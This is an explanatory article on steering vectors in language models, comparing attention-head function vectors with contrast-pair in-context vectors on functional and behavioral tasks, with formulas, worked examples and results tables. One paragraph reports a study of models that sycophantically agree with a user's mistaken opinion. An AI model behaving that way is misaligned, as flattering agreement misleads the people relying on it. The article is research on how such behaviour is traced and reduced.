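# Bottom-up and top-down steering vectors compared on in-context learning tasks

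## How function vectors and in-context vectors are made

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to push its output toward a chosen behavior without changing its weights. Steering is appealing largely because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and adds little computation at run time, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compares two of the many published methods for making such a vector: function vectors, which come from a small set of attention heads, and in-context vectors, which come from differences between contrasting examples.

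Both methods had good published results, but their developers had tested them on very different tasks, so the results didn't show which worked better, or on what. Brumley and colleagues ran both on the same tasks and found that one type of vector suits functional tasks and the other suits behavioral tasks. A functional task has one precise input-output rule, such as mapping a country to its capital. A behavioral task requires a broad change of style or attitude, such as removing the toxicity from a sentence.

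Both vectors are meant to replace in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model continues with "late" without being told that the task is to give opposites. A vector that represents the task should let the model do it without the examples.

### The residual stream and its parts

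Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after layer $\ell$, as

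$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron in layer $\ell$, which processes each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head in that layer. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Llama 2 7B, whose chat version Brumley and colleagues used for most of their experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024.

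Because every component adds into the same vector space, one can sum the outputs of heads in different layers and add the result at a single layer. The network never does this on its own, but Todd and colleagues justify it with an earlier finding that neighboring layers of a transformer can be swapped with little effect. They also tried adding each head's output at its own layer, which worked about equally well on most tasks.

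Brumley and colleagues call the function vector a bottom-up method and the in-context vector a top-down one. Bottom-up interpretability starts from individual components, such as neurons or attention heads, and works out what each contributes. Top-down interpretability starts from the whole-network activity that accompanies a high-level concept, without locating the components responsible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes taking a network apart to find out what the pieces do from proposing concepts and then looking for components that match them. In-context vectors fit the second approach only loosely, because making them involves no search for components.

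### The function vector

Todd and colleagues first tried a cruder method. They took many prompts that demonstrate antonyms, averaged the entire residual stream at the last token after layer 12 of GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model), and added that average to a prompt containing a new word and no examples. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently encoded the task, so they next looked for the components responsible.

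For each task $t$, they first collect a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts that make the task clear, each with ten correct examples followed by a query, and keep only prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first. They record every head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts. This average, $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$, is the head's typical output while the model performs task $t$.

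Next comes a prompt that does not show the task. In a shuffled-label prompt the inputs, the answers and the layout all stay, but the answers go to the wrong inputs. The model can still infer that a single word should come next, and it sees words of the right sort. Only the rule is missing. (Not entirely, in practice: a jumbled list of opposites still hints at opposites, and GPT-J gets 39.1% of queries right on shuffled prompts across six tasks.)

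Now they patch. They run the model on a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$ and, during the run, overwrite one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. If the probability of the right answer $y$ goes up, that head was carrying something the shuffled prompt lacked. The size of the rise is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

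where $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after reading $\tilde p$, and the symbol $:=$ marks the overwriting.

They repeat this for every head on 25 shuffled-label prompts per task, average each head's CIE over the prompts and over all the tasks, and rank the heads. This gives one list of heads per model, which they use for every task. The individual effects are small, with the strongest head in Llama 2 7B raising the probability of the right answer by about 0.047 on average. Todd and colleagues keep the top 10 heads in GPT-J, where adding more helps little on most tasks, and keep more in larger models, with 20 for Llama 2 7B and 100 for Llama 2 70B.

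With the set of top heads $\mathcal A$ in hand, the function vector for task $t$ is just the sum of their average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

To use $v_t$, they add it to the residual stream at the last token, at one layer about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 11 of 32 in Llama 2 7B). When the model has to write several words, they add the vector again at each new token.

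#### An antonym example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the prompts have three examples instead of ten. The correct prompt is "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, clean:", and the right answer is "dirty". The shuffled version is "hot: late, tall: cold, early: short, clean:". A second shuffled prompt ends in "empty", and its right answer is "full". The table shows the probability of the right answer, first with no change and then with the output of each of three heads, one at a time, replaced with its average over correct antonym prompts.

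| Query (right answer) | No patch | Head A patched | Head B patched | Head C patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean (dirty) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| empty (full) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Average CIE | | 0.04 | 0.005 | −0.005 |

Head A's CIE is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 on the first prompt and 0.23 − 0.20 = 0.03 on the second, so its average is 0.04. A real run would also average over other tasks before ranking the heads. Suppose the ranking stays the same and we keep two heads, A and B. If the residual stream had only three numbers, and the average outputs were (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) for A and (0.1, 0.3, 0.0) for B, the antonym vector would be their sum, (0.6, 0.1, 0.1). Adding this vector when the model runs on the bare prompt "rough:" should make "smooth" more likely.

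#### What the vector carries

Todd and colleagues show that the antonym function vector does not simply add a fixed offset to a word's vector, as one can sometimes do to get from "man" to "woman". The function vector works in both directions, taking "big" to "small" and "small" to "big". If adding the same offset $v$ did both, then $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$, which together give $2v = 0$, so $v$ would have to be zero.

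Function vectors have their strongest effects when added in the early and middle layers, and almost none in the late ones. A vector that only shifted the output toward the right word should still work when added late. Todd and colleagues conclude that the function vector triggers computation in later layers, which then compute the answer for the particular query.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied what each example contributes to a function vector. For each example in turn, they blocked the last token's attention to everything except that example and the query, then extracted a function vector. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors came close to the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). So each example seems to supply its own estimate of the task, and the heads add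 these estimates together.

#### The original results

Adding the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on zero-shot prompts, which contain a query but no examples. The tasks were antonyms, capitalization, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding a cruder vector, the average of the whole residual stream, brought GPT-J to only 9.5% on the same test, which is good evidence that selecting specific attention heads helped.

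These accuracies cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of the model's in-context ability the vector recovers rather than overall performance on the task. Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J test without this filter and got very similar results. The vector also worked outside the question-and-answer layout. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

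The vector had little effect on some of the further tasks tested on GPT-J: finding synonyms, naming an athlete's sport, lowercasing a first letter, and labeling a review as positive or negative.

Patching shows that a head can help when the prompt is broken, but not that the model depends on that head when the prompt is intact. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested for this dependence in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked heads by the same CIE and then disabled the top ones, replacing each head's output with its average across many tasks. Accuracy on prompts with ten examples fell substantially, which suggests that the CIE does find heads the model depends on. Accuracy fell less when they disabled induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Many researchers had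 thought these heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) also applied this method to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies it to models that read images, using randomly chosen objects instead of shuffled answers.

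### The in-context vector

Brumley and colleagues make an in-context vector from $k$ contrast pairs, without searching for heads. Each pair has a negative example $x_i$, which lacks the target behavior, and a positive example $y_i$, which shows it. They run the model on both examples and subtract the activations on the negative one from those on the positive one.

This leaves $k$ difference vectors, which the method must reduce to a single direction. According to Brumley and colleagues, in-context vectors and closely related methods either average the differences or take their principal direction, the line along which the differences vary most.

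The averaging version is easy to write down. With $h(\cdot)$ for the activations at some point in the network,

$$v = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big( h(y_i) - h(x_i) \big)$$

Averaging the differences gives the same result as averaging the positive and negative examples separately and then subtracting, so these vectors are often called mean-difference vectors. The subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, and the averaging should remove the details of individual pairs, leaving what the positive examples have in common and the negative ones lack.

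Much depends on what the pairs contain. Brumley and colleagues used one format for functional tasks and another for behavioral tasks. The examples below are made up but follow these formats.

| Task | Negative example | Positive example |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms (functional) | Question "hot", answer "lamp over Tuesday" | Question "hot", answer "cold" |
| Sentiment transfer (behavioral) | "Cold food and a rude waiter. Never again." | "Lovely food and a kind waiter. We'll be back." |

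In the functional pair, both examples contain the same question. The positive example gives the correct answer, and the negative example replaces it with a random string of one to five words, so the difference runs from a meaningless answer to a correct one. The behavioral pair uses the original text as its negative example and the rewritten text as its positive example, without a question-and-answer format. Its difference runs from one tone to the other.

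Brumley and colleagues chose these formats by trial. The functional format gave the strongest vectors on functional tasks, while the plain behavioral format reduced the model's fluency the least. They used GPT-4 to make the behavioral pairs. It rewrote toxic sentences from an existing dataset in respectful language, which gave 1,057 pairs, and turned 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews into short negative and positive versions.

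To steer with the finished vector, they multiply it by a number, the vector strength, and add it to the residual stream at every layer and every token position. This is a much broader intervention than adding a function vector at one layer. They tried a range of values for the strength and for $k$, and kept the best in-context vector for each task.

Brumley and colleagues did not search for a good strength for function vectors, but added them at their natural size. They did this because Todd and colleagues had never claimed that the strength could be varied, and because when Brumley and colleagues tried varying it, the model produced incoherent text. Opiełka and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have both managed to vary the strength, by multiplying function vectors by a scaling factor and searching for a good value. The fixed strength therefore seems to me to be a choice made for this comparison,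 not a property of function vectors.

An in-context vector is itself a difference. A function vector is a sum of the chosen heads' average outputs on correct prompts, and the shuffled-label prompts only help to choose those heads. The sum therefore includes whatever the heads would output regardless of the task. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tried subtracting that background, which they estimated from ordinary text. On Gemma-2-2B, with heads chosen by the CIE, the subtraction raised zero-shot accuracy on antonyms from 57% to 82% and helped on four of the other five tasks, with a tie on capitals. With heads chosen by their own method, the plain sum did as well or better on all six tasks.

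The table sets out the two recipes as Brumley and colleagues used them.

| | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source of activations | Average outputs of the 20 attention heads with the highest average CIE | Whole-network activations on contrast pairs, with no selection of components |
| Use of contrast | Shuffled-label prompts help to choose the heads; the vector itself involves no subtraction | The vector is a direction drawn from positive-minus-negative differences |
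| Layers | One, about a third of the way through (layer 11 of 32) | All |
| Token positions | The last token, then each new token as the model writes | Every token |
| Strength | Fixed at the vector's natural size | Chosen separately for each task |

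## What the experiment tested and found

Brumley and colleagues made both kinds of vector for every task, added each one while Llama 2-Chat 7B answered new prompts, and compared the outputs with the model's outputs without a vector. For detoxification, they also tested the base version of Llama 2 7B, which lacks the chat version's conversational training. They averaged their results over several random seeds. They report seven tasks but name only six, four functional and two behavioral.

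| Task | Type | What the model should produce | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Functional | A word with the opposite meaning | 2,398 word pairs |
| Synonym | Functional | A word with a similar meaning | 2,881 word pairs |
| Country-capital | Functional | The country's capital city | 197 pairs |
| Capitalize | Functional | The same word with a capital first letter | A word list from ChatGPT |
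| Detoxification | Behavioral | An inoffensive version of a toxic sentence | 1,057 sentence pairs |
| Sentiment transfer | Behavioral | A positive continuation of a negative review | 1,000 review pairs |

The functional datasets come from Todd and colleagues, who kept only one answer where a word had several possible antonyms or synonyms. Some valid synonyms therefore count as wrong answers, such as "huge" when the dataset pairs "big" with "large".

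### The prompts

A zero-shot prompt in this experiment has the letter Q and the input on one line, the letter A on the next, and no instruction. The input is a single word or country name for a functional task, and a whole toxic sentence or bad review for a behavioral task.

The original behavioral prompts for in-context vectors included the word "Paraphrase", an instruction to reword the sentence. Brumley and colleagues left it out so that any change would come from the vector alone. The unsteered model therefore receives an insult or a complaint with no indication of what to do with it, and its baseline score is how often it happens to reply inoffensively or cheerfully.

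They tested the functional tasks in two further settings. One was a prompt with three examples whose labels were shuffled, which still shows what an answer should look like. This seems to help a lot. When Todd and colleagues added function vectors to GPT-J, it reached 90.8% accuracy on shuffled prompts with ten examples, compared with 57.5% on zero-shot prompts.

The other setting was natural text, where the input sits inside an ordinary sentence. Todd and colleagues' templates for the country-capital task include "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit". When x was Thailand, GPT-J completed the sentence with the island of Koh Samui without steering, and with Bangkok when the country-capital vector was added. It named the capital on this template 23.2% of the time without the vector and 70.4% with it. Natural text is the hardest of the three settings for a steering vector because it looks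 least like the prompts that produced the vector.

Brumley and colleagues tested the behavioral tasks only on zero-shot prompts, so their evidence about transfer to new settings concerns functional tasks alone.

### Scoring the outputs

On functional tasks, an output is correct if its first word matches the first word of the right answer. This is slightly lenient for some capitals, since "San Salvador" would count as correct for Costa Rica, whose capital is San José. In natural text, where a model may well write "the" or "a" first, an output is correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it.

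Classifiers score the behavioral tasks. For detoxification, a safety classifier estimates the probability that the output is unsafe, and the output passes unless that probability exceeds 0.9. For sentiment transfer, a second classifier labels the output positive or negative. Both scores depend only on the output, so they measure its tone but not whether the model rewrote the sentence it received. For example, a harmless sentence would pass as a detoxification of an insult even if the two were unrelated.

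Steering can also damage the text itself, often by making the model repeat itself. Brumley and colleagues track this mainly with generation entropy, which they took from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a study of how to change individual facts stored in a model. The score is a weighted average of two entropies, one for two-word sequences and one for three-word sequences. Each has the form

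$$-\sum_k f(k)\,\log_2 f(k)$$

where $f(k)$ is the share of all sequences in the text that are sequence $k$.

The text "great food great food great food" contains five two-word sequences, of which three are "great food" and two are "food great". These shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.97. Its four three-word sequences split evenly between two types, for an entropy of 1. Six different words would give entropies of 2.32 and 2. Longer texts can reach higher scores, so the measure should only be used to compare outputs of similar length.

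A string of random words would have very high generation entropy, so a high score doesn't guarantee good writing. In the fact-editing study, two editing methods had almost identical scores on GPT-2 XL (621.9 and 621.4, on that study's larger scale), but fifteen volunteers who compared their texts found one method's somewhat less fluent. Brumley and colleagues add two simpler measures, Dist-1 and Dist-2, which count how many of the words and two-word sequences in an output are unique, so they also detect repetition but not nonsense.

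### Functional tasks

Function vectors beat in-context vectors on all four functional tasks in all three prompt settings, by a margin Brumley and colleagues call significant. In-context vectors still did better than the researchers had expected. On zero-shot prompts, both types generally raised accuracy well above the baseline.

Both types of vector lost accuracy when Brumley and colleagues moved them to natural text. Function vectors stayed considerably above the baseline on every task. In-context vectors kept their effect on some tasks, but on others they barely improved on the baseline or didn't improve on it at all. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a blog post co-written by members of the team, describes in-context vectors as performing poorly on functional tasks. That description fits some of the natural-text results but is too harsh for the zero-shot ones.

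Only the in-context vectors were tuned for each task, which makes the function vectors' lead on functional tasks more convincing. Tuning might have helped the function vectors too. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) multiplied function vectors by factors from 0.5 to 64 and found that changing the strength recovered performance in many models. The function vectors' lead on functional tasks may therefore understate what they can do, and their losses on behavioral tasks are harder to interpret.

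Brumley and colleagues give exact figures for only one functional task, capitalization. They made in-context vectors for it in two ways. The first followed the original method for in-context vectors and used five plain pairs, each with a negative and a positive example. The second used question-and-answer pairs in the functional format, with a random string as the negative answer.

| Capitalization, Llama 2-Chat 7B | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector, plain pairs | In-context vector, question-and-answer pairs |
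|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.8% | 97.1% | 25.9% | 66.5% |
| Generation entropy | 3.226 | 3.255 | 3.229 | 3.213 |
| Dist-1 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |

With plain pairs, the in-context vector did nothing useful. The method's developers had reported that in-context vectors could control capitalization, so Brumley and colleagues were puzzled and tried other formats. With question-and-answer pairs, the vector raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points and hardly changed fluency, so the earlier failure came from the format of the pairs.

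Results for "in-context vectors" depend partly on how the example pairs are written. Brumley and colleagues think the vectors overfit to the format of their examples and work well only when the test prompt closely resembles it. The question-and-answer pairs match the zero-shot prompts almost exactly but look nothing like natural text, which would explain the uneven results on natural text. Function vectors also depend on format to some degree. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal (pointing in unrelated directions) when extracted from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

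### Behavioral tasks

In-context vectors did better than function vectors on both detoxification and sentiment transfer. On sentiment transfer, function vectors made the model write positive text less often instead of more often. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* compares this with concepts that other researchers had found to be "anti-steerable", meaning that their steering vectors have the opposite of the intended effect.

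The in-context vectors were erratic on sentiment, however. Brumley and colleagues made several from different samples of review pairs, keeping the number of pairs and the steering strength the same. The effect ranged from strong to almost none, depending on which reviews were in the sample.

Brumley and colleagues present these main behavioral results only as charts, but they give exact figures for an earlier version of the experiment. In that version, they made the behavioral in-context vectors from question-and-answer pairs with random strings, the format that had worked for capitalization. The ± figures presumably show the spread across random seeds.

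| | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detoxification** | | | |
| Outputs not marked unsafe | 67.2% | 40.5 ± 33.1% | 96.2 ± 0.7% |
| Generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 ± 0.57 | 2.74 ± 0.12 |
| Dist-1 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 47.4 |
| **Sentiment transfer** | | | |
| Outputs marked positive | 23.8% | 15.4 ± 1.6% | 86.5 ± 4.1% |
| Generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 ± 0.06 | 2.37 ± 0.34 |
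| Dist-1 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 75.8 |

The in-context vectors look extremely effective here, but they badly damaged the text. On sentiment transfer, generation entropy fell from 3.52 to 2.37, roughly from the entropy of thirteen different words in a row to that of seven. Brumley and colleagues found that on behavioral tasks, vectors of this kind could make the model's language break down completely, even at small strengths.

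Two sample outputs from this format show how far the quality varied. One input was a review complaining that a car rental company had refused to match a price and that its staff were clueless. Llama 2-Chat with the sentiment vector continued with "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" This is close to ideal, because it reverses both complaints and still reads like a review. The other input was an insult aimed at political opponents. With the detoxification vector, the model wrote "However, the law", left a blank line and wrote it again. The output isn't toxic, but it isn't a polite version of the insult either.

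To avoid rewarding this sort of output, Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs with a generation entropy above 2.0. They also considered only in-context vectors for which at least 60% of the outputs passed this test. The car rental output passed and the repetitive one did not. The filter is sensible, but the percentages for in-context vectors can leave out up to 40% of the model's outputs.

This matters most for detoxification. If only 60% of the outputs passed the filter, a score of 96.2% would mean that about 58% of all outputs were both gradable and inoffensive, below the unsteered model's 67.2%. In the same worst case, the share for sentiment transfer would be about 52%, still more than twice the baseline of 23.8%. The true shares could be much higher, but the evidence of improvement is clearly stronger for sentiment transfer.

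The function vectors scored below the baseline on both tasks in this version. On detoxification, their spread of 33.1 points is nearly as large as their average score, so the average is a poor guide to how any one function vector would perform. Their generation entropy also varied a lot on that task, which suggests that some of them disrupted the text.

It is also unclear which model produced the detoxification numbers. The column heading is Llama 2 7B, but the caption lists Pythia 6.9B, which is about the same size. Brumley and colleagues also attribute their sample detoxification outputs to Pythia. For the sentiment numbers, the heading and caption both list Llama 2-Chat.

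For their main results, Brumley and colleagues went back to plain pairs of original and rewritten text, which improved fluency significantly but weakened the steering somewhat. In-context vectors that leave the model's language mostly intact should therefore be expected to score lower than 96.2% and 86.5%. The best format for functional tasks was close to the worst for fluency on behavioral tasks.

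### Vector strength and fluency

In the main results, the best vectors of both types affected fluency only slightly. For in-context vectors, this depended on choosing the right strength. Weak vectors often had no noticeable effect on the task, and vectors that were too strong made the text degenerate. The strength at which the text broke down varied widely between tasks, and Brumley and colleagues could not find a single value that steered strongly on all of them without significantly damaging the text.

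Anyone using an in-context vector on a new task would therefore have to search for a strength, measuring both fluency and success. A search guided only by the safety classifier could easily select a vector that makes the model repeat "However, the law", because the classifier would rate that text as safe.

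## Why each vector suits one kind of task

Brumley and colleagues hypothesize that a function vector works only if a small set of attention heads carries the task, and that broad behaviors such as politeness involve more of the network. They also hypothesize that an in-context vector works only if a single direction in the model's overall activity contains what the task needs, which they think is unlikely for a precise rule. They support the first hypothesis with measurements but the second only with an argument, and they say that the exact reasons for both methods' limits remain unclear.

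### Do a few heads carry the task?

For each task, Brumley and colleagues added up the average causal indirect effects (CIEs) of the top 20 heads. They report a strong correlation between this total and how well function vectors worked. The vectors did well on tasks with a high total, such as country-capital, and badly on tasks with a low total, such as detoxification.

The correlation covers only six tasks, and only two of them are behavioral. Anything else that separates those two from the functional tasks, such as the length of the answers, could produce the same pattern. The correlation is also partly built in, because the function vector is a sum of the same average outputs whose effect the CIE measures, so if those outputs have little effect, the vector should too. The correlation therefore shows where function vectors fail, but it doesn't explain why the heads have so little effect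 on those tasks.

Brumley and colleagues suggest both that tasks with low totals are "not mediated by attention alone" and that a few heads are not enough. The second claim is weaker and fits the evidence better, because the CIE tests one head at a time. If politeness depended equally on 200 of the model's 1,024 heads, each head would have a small CIE and the top 20 would account for a tenth of the effect, even though attention heads would produce all of it.

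The top heads can matter even when their CIE is low. Yin and Steinhardt found very low scores in Llama 2 7B compared with most of their other models, and suspect its architecture is the reason. But when they built function vectors from its top 2% of heads and added them to shuffled-label prompts, the model recovered, on average over 40 tasks, most of the accuracy it had with correct examples. This is a comparison between models, whereas Brumley and colleagues compare tasks within a model, but it is still a reason to be cautious about interpreting the size of the score.

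The CIE may also be the wrong measure for behavioral tasks. This is an inference from how the CIE works, not a published finding, and Brumley and colleagues don't discuss it. The CIE tracks the probability of one right answer. That works for naming the capital of France, because only "Paris" is correct. But "Only an idiot would park there" can be rewritten politely in many ways. If the dataset's version starts with "It" and a head makes the model more likely to start with "Please", the head may get a negative CIE even though it has made the model more polite.

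Shuffling the labels causes a further problem. In a shuffled detoxification prompt, every answer is still a polite sentence, but it no longer rewrites the insult above it. Because the prompt still demonstrates politeness, patching in a head that carries politeness would add little. The CIE therefore mainly measures how well a head restores the link between each insult and its rewrite, which isn't part of the safety classifier's final score.

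### Heads for precise tasks and heads for behaviors

Other work provides good evidence that a few heads carry precise tasks. Yin and Steinhardt chose heads using 26 tasks, then disabled them and measured the damage on 19 others, so these heads seem to serve in-context learning in general. In the Pythia models, heads with high CIEs emerged at around step 16,000 of 143,000 in training, long after induction heads (the copying heads), which emerged at around step 1,000. Many had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps models develop a more abstract mechanism. However, almost all of their tasks have short, definite answers, so we can't infer from the results which heads matter for tone.

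Two newer studies looked for heads behind broader behaviors and found them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) concerns models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Patching heads one at a time revealed a small group of early heads that seem to carry the user's opinion, and intervening on them substantially reduced the agreement. This kind of sycophancy still produces a specific wrong answer, so it is easier to study with patching than politeness is.

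*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) avoids the single-answer problem. The method takes pairs of long responses that differ in one respect, such as verse and prose, measures how much each head contributes to the contrast between the whole responses, and steers with the heads that contribute most. A sparse set of heads was enough to steer refusal, sycophancy and style. This is close to the test that the behavioral tasks needed, and it suggests that a few heads can control a broad behavior. The function vectors more likely failed on those tasks because the CIE, as Brumley and colleagues used it, picked the wrong heads.

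### Moving the vectors to other layers

Brumley and colleagues also varied the layers where they added each vector. They tried both types at the middle layer, the middle two and the middle four, and also tried function vectors at all layers.

On functional tasks, neither type of vector worked better at a new location than at its original one, and adding function vectors at several layers made them perform much worse. On behavioral tasks, moving function vectors from a third of the way through the model to the middle layer raised average performance by 10.36%, and adding them at two middle layers raised it by up to 21.36%. With more than two layers, fluency began to collapse.

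These gains are evidence that the chosen heads carry some information about the behavior, since a better location shouldn't help if the vector contained nothing about tone. Brumley and colleagues accept that function vectors carry some behavioral information, and suggest that the mechanisms for high-level concepts may lie in later layers than those for precise tasks. Their default location came from Todd and colleagues, who had developed function vectors mostly on short-answer tasks.

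The gain from using two layers may come simply from adding more of the vector. The residual stream carries additions forward, so adding the same vector at two neighboring layers is roughly like adding it once at double strength. Brumley and colleagues kept the strength fixed, so this test can't separate the effect of a better location from that of a stronger addition.

It is also unclear whether the gains are percentage points or relative increases. In the earlier version of the experiment, function vectors averaged about 28% over the two behavioral tasks, compared with 45.5% with no vector. A gain of 21.36 points would raise their average to about 49%, just above the unsteered model, while a relative gain of 21.36% would raise it to only 34%. These estimates are rough because the earlier averages may not match the main results exactly, but function vectors remain weak at these tasks even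 if the gain is in percentage points.

In-context vectors steered less well on every task when Brumley and colleagues added them at fewer layers. This result doesn't support the idea that in-context vectors are outperformed on precise tasks because they are added at every layer.

### What the comparison isolates

The experiment compares two complete methods that differ in almost every step, from the source of the activations to the layers and tokens where the vector is inserted. Any of these differences could produce a gap in performance. Subtraction alone can make a large difference, as it did when Adler and colleagues applied it to function vectors.

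A test of whether selecting heads helps or hurts would have to vary only the head selection. For example, one could use the same contrast pairs to compute one difference vector from the top heads and another from the whole residual stream, then add each at the same layers with the same search for a good strength. Brumley and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results can't show that function vectors are precise because of their bottom-up origin.

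The tuning also favored the in-context vectors. Brumley and colleagues briefly varied the number of shuffled prompts used to rank the heads for function vectors, but this took a lot of computation and made no significant difference. The imbalance weakens the behavioral result most, since the layer tests show that function vectors had room to improve on behavioral tasks. Function vectors did better on functional tasks despite the disadvantage.

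Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, which tested both methods on GPT-J with 15 short-answer tasks. On zero-shot prompts, in-context vectors scored higher on 14 of the 15 tasks, including antonyms and synonyms, where Brumley and colleagues had found the opposite. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, which is around five or six points for most scores. With five examples in the prompt, the two methods scored closer together, and in-context vectors led on nine tasks.

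| Zero-shot accuracy, GPT-J | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector | Learned head weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2.3% | 35.2% | 46.4% | 53.5% |
| Synonym | 1.2% | 2.7% | 14.2% | 18.8% |
| English to French | 0.0% | 23.4% | 40.2% | 53.5% |
| Product to company | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Finding a place name in a text | 6.6% | 37.9% | 26.4% | 27.3% |

Saglam and colleagues attribute the success of in-context vectors to using a separate vector for each layer. However, they tested a model other than Llama 2-Chat, and they wrote their own code for in-context vectors but used the original code for function vectors, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. Still, it would be unsafe to say that function vectors are better at precise tasks in general.

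The last column of the table shows the paper's own method. It gives every head in the model a weight, instead of keeping only the top heads and counting them equally, and builds one vector per layer from the weighted outputs. Gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce the error) trains the weights so that the model gives the right answer on shuffled-label prompts. This method had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 tests, which fits the idea that heads outside the top few also contribute, even on precise tasks. But the method also uses 10,000 examples per task and about 120,000 training steps, and adds vectors at every layer, so the wider choice of heads may not fully explain its accuracy.

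### Precise steering without selecting heads

If precise tasks needed causally selected heads, a vector made from the whole residual stream should do badly on them. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested such vectors on 12 tasks and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). Nadaf calls them function vectors, but they are mean-difference vectors, made without selecting heads.

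Nadaf makes each vector by recording the residual stream at the last token for 15 prompts with five worked examples each and for the same 15 queries without examples, then subtracting one average from the other. The vector is then added at a single layer, and only at the last token. Nadaf repeated this with eight templates per task. For each model, we average the results over the templates, and the table gives the range of these averages across the six models.

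| Task | No vector | Five examples in the prompt | Mean-difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.43–0.67 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.82–0.98 |
| Plural | 0.45–0.83 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.85–1.00 |
| Antonym | 0.02–0.63 | 0.66–0.86 | 0.74–0.88 |
| Country-capital | 0.02–0.53 | 0.10–1.00 | 0.24–0.98 |
| Synonym | 0.01–0.29 | 0.16–0.58 | 0.14–0.68 |
| Capitalize | 0.01–0.40 | 0.08–1.00 | 0.03–0.87 |
| Sentiment flip | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.05–0.20 |

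On many precise tasks, the vector does about as well as five examples in the prompt. The low scores for country-capital and capitalize come from the Mistral models, which also do badly on those tasks when given examples. Across tasks, a model's accuracy without steering predicted its accuracy with steering well (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has, and that a task's category matters mainly as a rough sign of whether the model can do it.

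The vectors also remained effective when the wording changed. On tasks where steering had worked at all, average accuracy fell by only 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the model, when Nadaf made a vector with one template and tested it on the others. The largest loss on the Llama base model was for English to Spanish, where accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.66.

Nadaf's test was easier than the one Brumley and colleagues used, which gave the model only a single word. Nadaf's templates all name or describe the task, as in "The opposite of X is". Nadaf also reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths, which makes the vectors look better, and doesn't compare them with vectors from selected heads, which might have done better. The results show that precise steering is possible without selecting heads, but selecting them may still help.

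These results also complicate Todd and colleagues' finding that, on GPT-J, an average of the whole residual stream did far worse than function vectors. That average involved no subtraction, so the finding may be weaker evidence for selecting heads than it seemed. Subtracting the activations on bare prompts may remove much of the same irrelevant information that selecting heads does, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also found that task vectors, which are taken from the residual stream without selecting heads, seem to extract task representations similar to those that function vectors extract.

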